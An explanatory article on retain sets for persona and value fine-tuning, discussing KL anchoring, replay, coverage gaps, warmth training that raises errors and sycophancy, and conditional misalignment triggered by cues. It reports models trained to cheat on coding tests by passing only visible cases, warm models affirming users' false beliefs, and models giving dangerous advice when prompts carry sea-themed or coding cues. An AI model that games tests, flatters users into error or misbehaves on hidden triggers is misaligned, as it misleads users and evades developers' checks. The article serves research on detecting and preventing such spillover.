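# Coverage gaps in retain sets for persona and value fine-tuning

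## What a retain set protects and what it leaves free

Persona fine-tuning is further training meant to change a language model's character, tone or values. Usually the model already works as an assistant, and the developer wants to change one thing about it, such as making its replies warmer or reducing flattery. The developer commonly collects example conversations that show the desired character and trains the model to imitate them. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) used this method to teach models single traits, such as cooperation or risk affinity, from fifty demonstrations each. A persona edit is one such change, and the reference model is the model before that edit.

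Fine-tuning tends to change a model's behavior beyond the kinds of cases in the training examples. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found that as a trained persona appeared more often inside the training domain, it often appeared correspondingly more often outside it. Spillover is a change in a trait or setting that the developer did not mean to affect. A setting is a kind of context in which people use the model, such as short English chat, tool use or roleplay. Hunter and colleagues measure spillover between traits by raising trait A and subtracting the model's earlier score on trait B from its new one. For example, a model trained to claim that it is sentient often became more power-seeking.

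The most alarming form of spillover is emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, recount the case that gave it the name. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, and it went on to give harmful answers to everyday questions that had nothing to do with code. (When the behaviour appears only if the prompt contains cues from the harmful training data, it is conditional misalignment.)

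To limit spillover, developers add a retain set, which is a set of prompts, with or without responses, used during fine-tuning to keep the model's behaviour on those prompts unchanged. The term is familiar from machine unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model, where *CURaTE* (2026) describes a retain set as representative examples of what the model should still know. It is difficult to make these examples representative. Every retain set comes from a preservation distribution, meaning the range and proportions of prompts and contexts that the developer chose to sample. A coverage gap is a setting or behaviour that matters in use but is absent or nearly absent from that distribution.

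### Replay and KL anchoring

Developers use retain data in two ways. One is replay, which means mixing examples of the old behaviour into the new training data so that the model learns both with the same loss. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes using replay to train Jupiter-N, a model built on the open Nemotron 3 Super. The training mix included some of Nemotron's original post-training data and fresh responses from the unmodified model.

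The other is KL anchoring, which works on probabilities. A language model writes its response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one such distribution $Q$ lies from another, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\big[\ln P(v) - \ln Q(v)\big]$$

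The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. KL anchoring adds the average divergence on the retain prompts to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{T_j}\sum_{t=1}^{T_j} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid r_j, z_{j,<t}) \parallel p_\theta(\cdot \mid r_j, z_{j,<t})\big)$$

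Here $\theta$ is the weights being trained, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the ordinary loss on the persona examples, which is low when the model gives the wanted replies a high probability. The $j$-th of the $N$ retain prompts is $r_j$, its response $z_j$ has $T_j$ tokens, and $z_{j,<t}$ is the part of that response before position $t$. The frozen reference model's distribution is $p_0$, and that of the model being trained is $p_\theta$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much progress on the task the developer will give up to avoid one nat of average drift. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) uses this form with $\lambda = 0.25$ and 9,600 prompts, which the reference model answers once before training starts. Other work, such as *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026), swaps the two distributions. The order matters, and comes up again below.

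*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that replay, meaning next-token training on stored responses, is equivalent in expectation to KL anchoring if the reference model wrote those responses. The average of $-\log p_\theta$ over text sampled from the reference model $p_0$ is the KL divergence plus the entropy of $p_0$, which training cannot change. Replay therefore optimizes the same objective in this case, but with a noisier estimate.

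Replay and KL anchoring can have different effects when someone else wrote the retain responses. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on Verilog, a hardware description language, using another model's pretraining corpus as retain data. Replaying that corpus caused more forgetting than using no retain data, whereas KL anchoring on the same text removed nearly all of the forgetting. This is probably because replay trains the model to write like the corpus, while the KL penalty only keeps its predictions on that text close to what they were before fine-tuning. This seems an important warning for persona work, since training on someone else's responses also teaches the model their style.

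A KL penalty can also be computed on the fine-tuning inputs themselves, and the literature does not always separate the two cases. Kaczér and colleagues, for example, test a penalty computed over the same data that teaches the new behaviour. The argument for this approach comes from *RL's Razor* (2025), which found that divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, reliably predicted how much the model forgot elsewhere. Later papers found a weaker relationship. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) puts the correlation between divergence and loss on other tasks at 0.52, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that it was often negative on one of two datasets, though with only six points per comparison. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*: forgetting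 is drift on the old inputs, and drift on the new inputs can serve as a proxy for it only when the two kinds of input are close.

Shi and colleagues taught three small models new facts and compared a KL penalty on the fine-tuning inputs with one on general retain prompts. Plain fine-tuning lowered scores on five general benchmarks by 28.1 points on average. The loss was 20.6 points with the penalty on the fine-tuning inputs and 2.4 with it on the retain prompts. The comparison is not quite fair, because the retain prompts gave the penalty about ten times as many token positions to act on. A further control used exactly as many response tokens as the retain prompts did, but took them from text that the model wrote with no prompt. Marek and colleagues chose this source because they saw no clear way to collect prompts that cover everything a model has learned. The loss was then 9.2 points, so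 where the penalty is applied matters even at equal size. These results concern facts and benchmark scores in models of about four billion parameters, and a persona edit may behave differently. But the fine-tuning inputs look like an even worse place for the penalty in a persona edit, since they are exactly the prompts on which the developer wants the model to change.

### What an average hides

The penalty is an average over the retain set, and a developer who watches training usually watches that one number. Suppose the preservation distribution consists of several settings, where setting $i$ has weight $w_i$ and mean divergence $D_i$, and suppose the overall mean is at most $e$:

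$$\sum_i w_i D_i \le e$$

KL divergence is never negative, so each term in the sum is at most $e$, which gives $D_i \le e / w_i$. A setting reaches this limit when it accounts for all of the permitted drift.

The table below assumes $e = 0.01$ nats per token. Its last column converts the drift $D$ into $\sqrt{D/2}$, which by Pinsker's inequality is the most that the probability of any given set of next tokens can change on average.

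| Share of the retain set | Largest possible drift (nats per token) | Largest average change in a next-token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 0.71 |
| 0% | no bound | no bound |

At a drift of 1.0, the model may be an entirely different character in that setting, and the logged average would still be 0.01. These are worst cases, and real drift will mostly be well below them. A developer can measure it by logging the divergence separately for each setting, except for settings with weight zero, where there is nothing to log.

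The same arithmetic applies within a single response. If a 300-token response has a mean divergence of 0.01 nats per token, the total is 3 nats, and a single token may account for all of it. This matters particularly for values, because the choice between refusing and complying often falls within the first few tokens.

$\lambda$ sets how heavily training penalizes average drift, and $e$ is the average drift at the end of the run, so choosing $\lambda$ doesn't fix any of these numbers in advance. Raising $\lambda$ will generally lower $e$, which lowers every limit in the table except the one in the last row.

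### Settings the retain set never samples

Even without a bound, a retain set can protect other contexts. Shi and colleagues explain that the penalty acts directly on the model only at the retained prompts and the partial responses that follow them, and affects other contexts only through shared parameters. How much protection this provides is an empirical question. The toy model below illustrates the effect, but nobody has fitted it to a language model.

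We can describe an edit's effect in each setting by one number, the shift, which is 0 if the model behaves as before and 1 if its persona changes fully. We model the shift in setting $i$ as $s + u_i$, where $s$ is common to all settings and $u_i$ is specific to setting $i$. The task requires a shift of 1 in its own setting, and each of $k$ retained settings requires a shift of 0. Many combinations of $s$ and the $u_i$ satisfy these requirements, and we assume that training finds the one with the smallest sum of squares.

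Once $s$ is given, the specific parts follow. The task setting needs $1 - s$, every retained setting needs $-s$, and an unsampled setting needs nothing, so its specific part stays at zero. The sum of squares is

$$s^2 + (1-s)^2 + k s^2$$

and its derivative vanishes where $s - (1-s) + ks = 0$, that is, at

$$s = \frac{1}{k+2}$$

An unsampled setting shifts by exactly $s$, which is 1/2 with no retained settings, 1/3 with one, and 1/6 with four. More examples of a setting already in the retain set change nothing, because they repeat a requirement the solution already meets.

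*RA$^2$* (2026) reports a rough real-world parallel to that last point, from unlearning. Cutting the retain data from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, while holding the total number of presentations constant, changed the score on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU from 56.6 to 56.0. Scores at the sizes in between fell as low as 52.9, with no steady trend. However, a multiple-choice benchmark would probably miss a change in character.

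The toy model leaves out a good deal. Real training weighs the penalty against the task, so shifts in retained settings end up near zero rather than exactly zero. Prompts within one setting differ from each other, and adding more of them does reduce sampling error. The toy model also reduces behaviour to one number. Gradient descent need not find the smallest solution, and a real model may instead learn a rule that depends on cues in the prompt. Its behaviour on the retained prompts would then stay the same, while the persona change would remain wherever the cues appear. The common part may also require smaller parameter changes than the specific ones. Kaczér and colleagues cite work by Soligo and colleagues in which becoming generally misaligned took smaller parameter changes than becoming misaligned in one domain only. If the squared common part counts for a tenth as much in the sum, an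 unsampled setting shifts by 0.91 without retain data and by 0.48 with one retained setting.

Equal sharing is the most optimistic of the assumptions. Suppose instead that settings fall into two families, short factual exchanges and personal conversations, each with its own common part in addition to $s$. If the edit is made in one kind of personal conversation and there is no retain data, another kind of personal conversation shifts by 2/3. Retaining factual exchanges lowers this shift a little, but never below 0.6, however many factual settings are retained. Retaining a single personal setting lowers it to 0.4.

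*I-CARE* (2026) tested differently composed retain sets when making a text-to-image model unlearn the concept "football field". It measured the change in CLIP score, which rates how well a picture matches its prompt. When the retain set contained only sport-related scenes, the score fell by 0.1 points for indoor basketball courts and 1.6 for indoor tennis courts. When it contained only scenes unrelated to sport, both scores fell by about 15.5 points. This is more direct evidence on coverage than most of what exists for language models, but unlearning an image concept differs considerably from changing a chatbot's values.

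The encouraging case among language models comes from Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained models either to mention goblins or to cheat on coding tests by writing code that passes only the visible test cases. During training, the system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's message) was "You are a helpful assistant". The retain term, a KL anchor, covered only the model's default prompt, with no added instruction. Without the anchor, Qwen3-4B cheated 69.5% of the time under other prompts, which included a detective, a merchant and a string of nonsense. With it, the rate fell to 10.7%, while cheating under the training prompt remained as common as before. The average over other prompts includes the anchored default prompt, but as one of sixteen prompts it can explain at most about six points of the fall. On the larger Llama-3.1-8B,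 the rate fell from 87.1% to 24.5%, so a lot of spillover remained.

In these experiments, then, protection transferred between system prompts placed before the same kind of user request. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether it also transfers to contexts that build up over several turns, or that a document or the user's framing implies. General retain data does not always help either. *CapTrack* (2026) compared models trained on legal material with and without general replay data, and found that replay reduced forgetting for some capabilities and increased it for others.

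Close to the reference model, the retain penalty is roughly quadratic in the weights, and Shi and colleagues show that only the retained contexts determine its curvature. The penalty may have flat directions, along which the weights can move with almost no effect on it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) suggests that persona changes may lie along such directions when the anchor is a fixed pool of reference text, because the persona can change while next-token predictions on that text hardly do. If this is right, a low divergence on ordinary text is weak evidence that the persona is unchanged. However, a persona change that users can notice must alter the model's output probabilities in some contexts, and the penalty will rise if the retain set includes those contexts.

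### Prompt coverage and trajectory coverage

A retain set can contain the right prompts and still leave much of the resulting conversation unconstrained. The penalty in the objective above compares the two models at each point along $z_j$, a response by the reference model. Prompt coverage means which prompts $r_j$ the set includes, while trajectory coverage means which continuations of those prompts the penalty is applied to. With stored reference responses, the penalty is applied only to continuations the reference model tends to write.

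Suppose the reference model almost never opens a reply with a term of endearment such as "sweetheart", and the edited model does so one time in ten, with its other probabilities scaled down proportionally. The divergence at the first token is $-\ln 0.9$, or about 0.105 nats. If nothing else changes along a reference response of 100 tokens, the mean divergence is about 0.001 nats per token, a tenth of the $e$ in the earlier example. But one reply in ten now starts with a term that opens no retained response, so the loss has never included what the model writes after it.

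What the penalty does limit is how often the edited model departs from familiar responses. Luo and colleagues, who work with models that handle both images and text, prove a bound of this type for a model's expected reward on an old task:

$$|\eta(\tilde\pi) - \eta(\pi)| \le B \sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

The left side is the difference in expected reward between the old model $\tilde\pi$ and the new model $\pi$. On the right, $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the mean divergence per token over partial responses that the old model produces. Because $H$ is inside the square root, the guarantee weakens as responses get longer. Many ordinary chat replies are longer than 200 tokens, and with $H = 200$ and $\bar{D} = 0.01$ the right side already equals $B$, so the bound permits a total loss of performance.

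One remedy is to apply the penalty to responses that the edited model writes itself. Zhao and colleagues do this in the reinforcement-learning version of their method. They also reverse the order of the distributions, which heavily penalizes outputs that the reference model would hardly ever produce. In the endearment example, if the reference model gave that opening a probability of one in a million, the reversed divergence at the first token would be about 1.06 nats, ten times the forward value. With this remedy, the developer has to generate new responses throughout training.

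Coverage gaps are larger in conversations and agentic tasks because the model's outputs affect its later inputs. A user's second message responds to the model's first reply, and the next screen of a web task depends on the model's last click. If every earlier assistant turn in the retain set comes from the reference model, the edited model does not receive its own earlier turns as input until deployment.

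### Why a matching test set misses the gaps

If developers split one pool of prompts into retain data and test data, the test score is an average with the same weights $w_i$ as the penalty, so it has the same gaps in coverage. A setting with weight zero supplies no test prompts. A setting with a weight of 1% is missing from more than a third of random test sets of 100 prompts. In a test set of 500, it supplies about five prompts, and if the model fails on all of them, the score falls by one percentage point, which most developers would attribute to noise.

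*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) documents a severe case from unlearning. An existing evaluation measured retention on the same examples used for training, and a three-billion-parameter Llama model appeared to have forgotten what it should and kept the rest. A wider set of questions, ranging from the target topic to distant ones, revealed substantial damage to knowledge the model should have kept. The case is only partly parallel, because testing on the training examples is a cruder mistake than testing on fresh prompts from the same distribution. The 2.4-point loss in *InstructReplay* is a closer parallel. Shi and colleagues note that their five benchmarks test some of the same kinds of task as their retain prompts, which came in equal parts from instruction following, academic tasks, mathematics, code and translation. They also note that they did not test safety behaviour or long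 contexts.

The scoring method can also create a coverage gap. In the same experiments, plain fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 45 points on instruction following but by only 0.4 on MMLU. Shi and colleagues scored MMLU by the probability of each answer option, so it did not test the model's written replies, where the damage was.

A developer can detect a gap only by testing a held-out setting, meaning a whole setting left out of both the training data and the retain data. In the toy model, the measured shift on retained settings is zero whether the retain set contains one setting or four. On an unsampled setting, the shift is 1/3 with one retained setting and 1/6 with four.

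## Warmth training and the errors that standard benchmarks missed

Testing models in an extra setting can reveal errors that standard benchmarks miss. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) fine-tuned five language models to reply more warmly, then asked them factual questions, some plain and some accompanied by remarks about the user's feelings. A revised version appeared in Nature as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). Sycophancy here means affirming a user's beliefs, whether or not they are true.

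The study did not use a retain set. Every training response was warm, and the researchers neither replayed the models' original answers nor added a KL penalty. The study therefore cannot show how well a retain set works, but it does show where a warmth edit causes errors, and so which prompts a retain set would have needed to include.

### Training the warm models

Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models released in 2024: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B and GPT-4o. They took their training conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of about 100,000 donated chats. They sampled equally from six categories (refusals, factual questions, creative writing, technical work, advice and everything else), which gave 1,617 conversations with 3,667 model responses. GPT-4o rewrote each response in the voice of a close, supportive friend, under instructions to validate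 the user's feelings and leave the facts unchanged. To check this, they compared 50 rewritten messages with the originals.

The researchers included refusals so that the models would keep refusing harmful requests. This was also a decision about coverage, although it concerned the training data rather than a retain set.

To measure warmth, the researchers collected replies to 1,500 new ShareGPT prompts and used GPT-2 to estimate how much more likely each reply was after "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models' replies warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the study compares each original model with the version trained for two passes.

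### Plain questions, sad users and false beliefs

The factual questions came from four sources. TriviaQA tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and Disinfo tests conspiracy theories. MedQA contains medical exam questions, which the researchers reworded as questions about a relative. They used 125 questions from Disinfo and 500 from each of the others. The models answered in free text and GPT-4o marked the answers. The marking was lenient because, under the preprint's instructions, a reply is correct if any part of it matches the right answer. A reply that wavers between the truth and a myth could pass, so the study may understate the damage.

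On plain questions, the warm models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that controls for task and model.

The researchers then added a first-person remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original models was 8.87 points when the remark expressed sadness, anger or happiness, 7.42 when it made the stakes high or low, and 6.55 when it expressed closeness to the model, deference to it or authority over it.

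The average for emotional remarks combines very different results. The gap was 11.9 points with sad remarks, but with angry or happy ones it did not differ significantly from the gap on plain questions. Closeness made no significant difference either, which is a little surprising because the training responses imitated a close friend. Deference narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. "Emotional conversation" therefore seems too broad to treat as one setting, since a retain set could contain plenty of cheerful and angry users and still miss sad ones, for whom the gap was largest.

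In another variant, the user also stated a wrong answer as their own belief. The gap was then 11 points, or 12.1 when the user also expressed an emotion. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* (2026), gives a larger figure of 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes, where the paper's abstract has percentage points. Even in percentage points, this range describes the worse conditions, not the average. In the preprint's results by model, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B lost more than 10 points in most conditions, but the two Llama models did so only with sad users.

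The table compares some of those results with three standard benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics), and AdvBench (how often a model refuses harmful requests). Each entry is the change in score, in percentage points, after warmth training.

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | AdvBench refusals | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | −8.6 | −1.9 | +0.4 | −0.2 | −13.0 | −5.2 | −15.1 |
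| Llama-70B | −0.1 | −0.4 | −1.9 | −4.8 | −11.5 | −4.5 | −10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | +1.2 | +0.1 | −0.3 | −9.7 | −20.8 | −13.2 | −27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.0 | −2.7 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −9.2 | −13.4 | −13.9 |
| GPT-4o | −2.1 | +0.8 | −0.2 | −4.1 | −2.3 | −6.8 | −6.9 |

Apart from Llama-8B's fall on MMLU, the benchmark results would worry few developers. Qwen-32B improved slightly on MMLU, but its accuracy fell 27.5 points with sad users who held false beliefs. Llama-8B is the clearest case of a coverage gap, because it answered plain questions as accurately as before warmth training but lost 13 points when the user was sad. The original Llama-8B was no less accurate with sad users than on plain questions, so the sad remarks did not simply make the questions harder.

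For Mistral-Small and GPT-4o, however, the loss was smaller with sad users than on plain questions. A developer therefore cannot assume that a setting that reveals errors in one model will reveal them in another.

AdvBench, the refusal benchmark, may also have missed a change. The researchers counted refusals on the factual questions by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". On MedQA, refusals fell from 708 to 56 for Llama-8B and from 633 to 50 for Llama-70B, while both models' AdvBench scores changed by less than two points. Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B refused slightly more often than before. Some of the Llama drop may reflect wording, because a warm model can decline without using a stock phrase. But MedQA scoring excludes refusals, so the warm Llama models probably also got some questions wrong that the originals had declined to answer.

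### One question in two settings

The Oxford Internet Institute's project page, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models call this a hoax, but a warm model may reply that coughing "can sometimes provide relief".

Suppose a retain set contains the neutral prompt "Can coughing stop a heart attack?" A distressed version, using one of the study's sad remarks, would be "I'm feeling down about everything lately. Can coughing stop a heart attack?" Both prompts ask for the same fact, and the correct answer is no. If the developer sorts retain prompts by topic, the two look like duplicates, and a filter for near-duplicates might remove one.

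The neutral and distressed prompts are separate contexts for a KL penalty. After the neutral prompt, the reference model will probably begin with "No", and the penalty keeps the edited model close to that response. After the distressed prompt, the edited model will probably begin with a sentence of comfort and must then contradict a popular belief, which it never does in the retained text. Retaining the neutral prompt might still protect answers to the distressed one through shared parameters, but the Llama-8B results give little reason to count on this. The model's accuracy on plain questions hardly changed even without a retain set, so retaining those questions would have corrected almost no factual errors.

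A retain set made of standard benchmark material would have had the same weakness. In questions like those in MMLU, GSM8K and AdvBench, no users disclose a feeling and few state a mistaken belief. Sampling from real conversations would help only somewhat. Ibrahim and colleagues note that messages combining personal disclosure, emotion and a factual question may be rare in practice, and a model's behavior can change a lot in a rare setting with little effect on the average divergence.

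Adding the distressed prompt to the retain set with the reference model's own response creates another problem, because the penalty then preserves the old tone along with the fact, and this is where the developer most wants a warmer tone. A warm and correct reply would suit this prompt better, even though the reference model would not have written it. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training data that shows warm but honest disagreement, such as responses from skilled therapists, but they did not test this.

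### Is warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning on almost anything can damage a model, so the errors might not have come from warmth. To test this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the responses rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. They were lower than the warm models' in every condition, and significantly lower in 79% of them. Warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the warm models' average rise in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

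The cold models rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that any fine-tuning on these conversations would have done the same harm. Fine-tuning itself could still have contributed alongside warmth, because cold is not a neutral style. In the preprint, Llama-70B became 7.1 points more accurate on plain questions after cold training. If a terse style improves accuracy, that gain could hide damage from the fine-tuning. The missing control is a model trained on the original responses, without rewriting.

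In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the ShareGPT dataset at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations. They fine-tuned three models on warm rewrites of the responses and, separately, on the original responses as a control. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9 points on TruthfulQA in both cases. On TriviaQA, a DeepSeek-R1 model lost 14 points with the original responses and 5 with the warm ones, but the other two models lost more with the warm ones. They conclude that the root cause is distribution shift, the mismatch between ShareGPT chats and the test questions.

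This seriously challenges the claim that warmth caused all of the losses on plain questions, but it is a weaker challenge on sycophancy and sad users. A dataset ten times as large allows more ordinary forgetting. The sycophancy test could detect almost no decline, because the unmodified models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time. The mathematics scores are also hard to compare across the two studies. The original Llama-3.1-8B scores 39% on GSM8K in one and 77% in the other, which suggests that the prompts or the marking differed considerably.

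General forgetting does not explain why a sad remark should increase the model's errors. Qwen-32B lost 9.7 points on plain questions and 20.8 with sad users after warmth training, but only 1.2 and 0.6 after cold training on the same conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt, which cannot cause forgetting because it doesn't change the weights. Qwen-32B still lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. The best test would be to give the questions from sad users to a model trained on unrewritten responses.

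In a second experiment that bears more directly on coverage, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues built a training set of 4,803 examples from ten datasets, each matched to a capability they planned to test. After training on these examples, all with warm responses, Llama-3.1-8B lost only 1 point on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. Training data that covers a task seems to protect performance on it, even when the tone changes. But they chose the data to match the tests, so the result is weak evidence about settings that neither includes.

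They also made a version of this dataset in which the tone depended on the subject. Mathematics questions got direct replies, medical questions got professional ones, and requests for emotional support got warm ones. On MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, the uniformly warm version lowered the three models' scores by 23, 9 and 13 points. With tone matched to subject, two scores fell by 8 and 6 points and the third rose by 20. Since the prompts were identical, the tone of the replies caused the difference, which fits poorly with the claim that warmth is not the cause. Matching tone to subject would not resolve the coughing question, though, because a distressed user asking about heart attacks needs both medical information and emotional support.

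### When agreement is part of the edit

Arguably, some added agreement is part of warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues define a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent, and they cite research that people convey warmth partly by avoiding direct contradiction. Users may also reward agreement. Stanford (2026) reports a study in which people preferred chatbots that were too agreeable about interpersonal matters, even though those chatbots left them more convinced that they themselves were right. A developer who measures warmth by user ratings would therefore count some sycophancy as success.

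The objection is somewhat persuasive where there is no clear right answer. If someone complains about a colleague, the developer may have wanted gentler disagreement. The objection is very weak for the coughing question, because no sensible specification of warmth includes false first-aid advice. The developer needs to write down the intended changes before training, because afterwards they could easily relabel an unwelcome result as intended.

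Scoring emotional validation and sycophancy separately makes such a specification testable. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, built a benchmark of 500 scenarios in which a simulated user talks with a model over five exchanges. A judge model gives each conversation separate scores for sycophancy and "calibrated validation", which means acknowledging what the user feels without exaggerating it or taking over their decisions. In one example, a user believes that the earth is flat and has just been humiliated for saying so. A good reply is kind about the humiliation but still says that the earth isn't flat. A warmth edit should improve the validation score without changing the sycophancy score.

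A single score can mislead in either direction. Some earlier tests count any acknowledgement of feelings as sycophancy, so they would penalize the warmth that training is meant to produce. A test that only measures whether a model sticks to the facts would reward it for becoming cold. Pulipaka and colleagues found that eight widely used models either gave way under sustained pressure or became dismissive when instructed to put accuracy first.

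The system-prompt results can also help separate errors that warmth requires from spillover, because they show how accurate a model is when it is only prompted to be warm. In the preprint, a warm system prompt made Llama-70B 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions and 2.1 points more accurate with sad users. Warmth did not require errors in that model, so its losses after fine-tuning look like spillover. Qwen-32B lost 5.1 points with sad users when prompted to be warm and 20.8 when fine-tuned. Warmth itself could arguably explain the first 5 points, but hardly the other 16. This comparison is fair only if the prompted and fine-tuned versions are about equally warm, which a developer would have to check.

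For individual prompts, a developer can run a cheaper test with four written replies to the distressed question: a warm correct one, a warm incorrect one, a plain correct one and a plain incorrect one, as similar in length as possible. For each reply $y$ to prompt $r$, the edit changes the log-probability by

$$g(y) = \ln p_\theta(y \mid r) - \ln p_0(y \mid r)$$

Suppose, for illustration, that $g$ is 6 for the warm correct reply, 8 for the warm incorrect one and −4 for both plain ones. The warm correct reply has gained 10 nats relative to the plain correct one, which is the intended change. But the warm incorrect reply has gained 2 nats relative to the warm correct one, so the odds of the error among warm replies have risen by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, while the odds among plain replies have not changed. A KL penalty computed along plain reference responses would reflect the change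 of tone but could miss the factual error entirely. Because this test covers only four of the many replies a model might write, it can only flag prompts for a closer look at the model's own answers.

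## Benign data mixed into training and misbehaviour that returns with cues

The warmth study had no retain set, but research on emergent misalignment often includes something close to one. Researchers mix benign examples into harmful training data to stop the harm from spreading, and this works on the usual tests. However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that the misbehaviour can return when a prompt resembles the harmful examples.

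In conditional misalignment, a narrow cue triggers broad misbehaviour. For example, a model trained on insecure code may give dangerous advice or endorse extreme views on any subject when a prompt looks like a coding task.

In these experiments, the benign examples serve as replay data, the harmful examples stand in for the persona edit, and prompts that contain a cue are not covered by the replay data. Most of the tests use eight open-ended questions from Betley and colleagues' original work, such as how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored. A judge model scores each answer, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment with human values.

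### Poisonous fish recipes

Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something dangerous, such as oleander leaves on baked cod, and every other dish was safe. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% poisonous recipes. They used the same instructions to generate both kinds of recipe, so the two looked alike apart from the fish and the poison.

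The researchers then asked each of the eight questions in an ordinary version and a sea-themed one. With 20% poisonous recipes in its training data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions. In the sea-themed versions, 8.7% of answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner party with historical figures. The model matched the original's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, so a developer who ran only standard tests would not have noticed the misalignment.

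In the appendix to Dubiński and colleagues' paper, GPT-4.1 misbehaved on several ordinary questions even when the mix contained 10% poisonous recipes, and more visibly at 30%. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that ordinary questions drew no misaligned answers at any mixing fraction. Replay therefore protected behaviour on ordinary questions only partly in GPT-4.1, though it worked well in the other model.

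The benign data had a coverage gap because it included no safe fish recipe. The model also failed on prompts that shared only a theme with the missing examples, such as one from someone bored on a fishing trip. A developer who listed the kinds of request absent from the retain set would therefore have underestimated where the model could go wrong.

In a replication reported in *ContextLift*, Mai and Kaczér (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,200 of the poisonous recipes and 4,800 harmless ones. The model gave misaligned answers to 5.4% of ordinary questions, rising to 17.8% after a sea-themed cue and 25.3% after a sentence about cooking. The cooking result complicates this reading, because the benign data covered cooking better than anything else. The model may have replied to the cooking sentence with a poisonous recipe, which would be the trained behaviour and not a new failure. In their other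 experiments, the model often answered the added sentence and ignored the question.

### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

In the second experiment, the harmful and benign data had almost nothing in common. Dubiński and colleagues mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with ordinary chat, using prompts from a public Anthropic dataset and responses from GPT-4.1. The chat data was therefore replay of the reference model's own responses when they trained GPT-4.1, but not when they trained GPT-4o.

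The cue was a system prompt with instructions to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The prompt was harmless, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under it. The table shows the average rates of misaligned answers over the eight questions.

| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Without the coding prompt | With the coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
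| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

With 80% chat data in the mix instead of 10%, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers under the coding prompt was less than three points lower. GPT-4.1's rate was 12 points lower, but nearly a third of its answers were still misaligned. Even with only 5% insecure code in the mix, the models gave some misaligned answers under that prompt. Adding more chat data therefore did little for a setting that the chat data did not cover.

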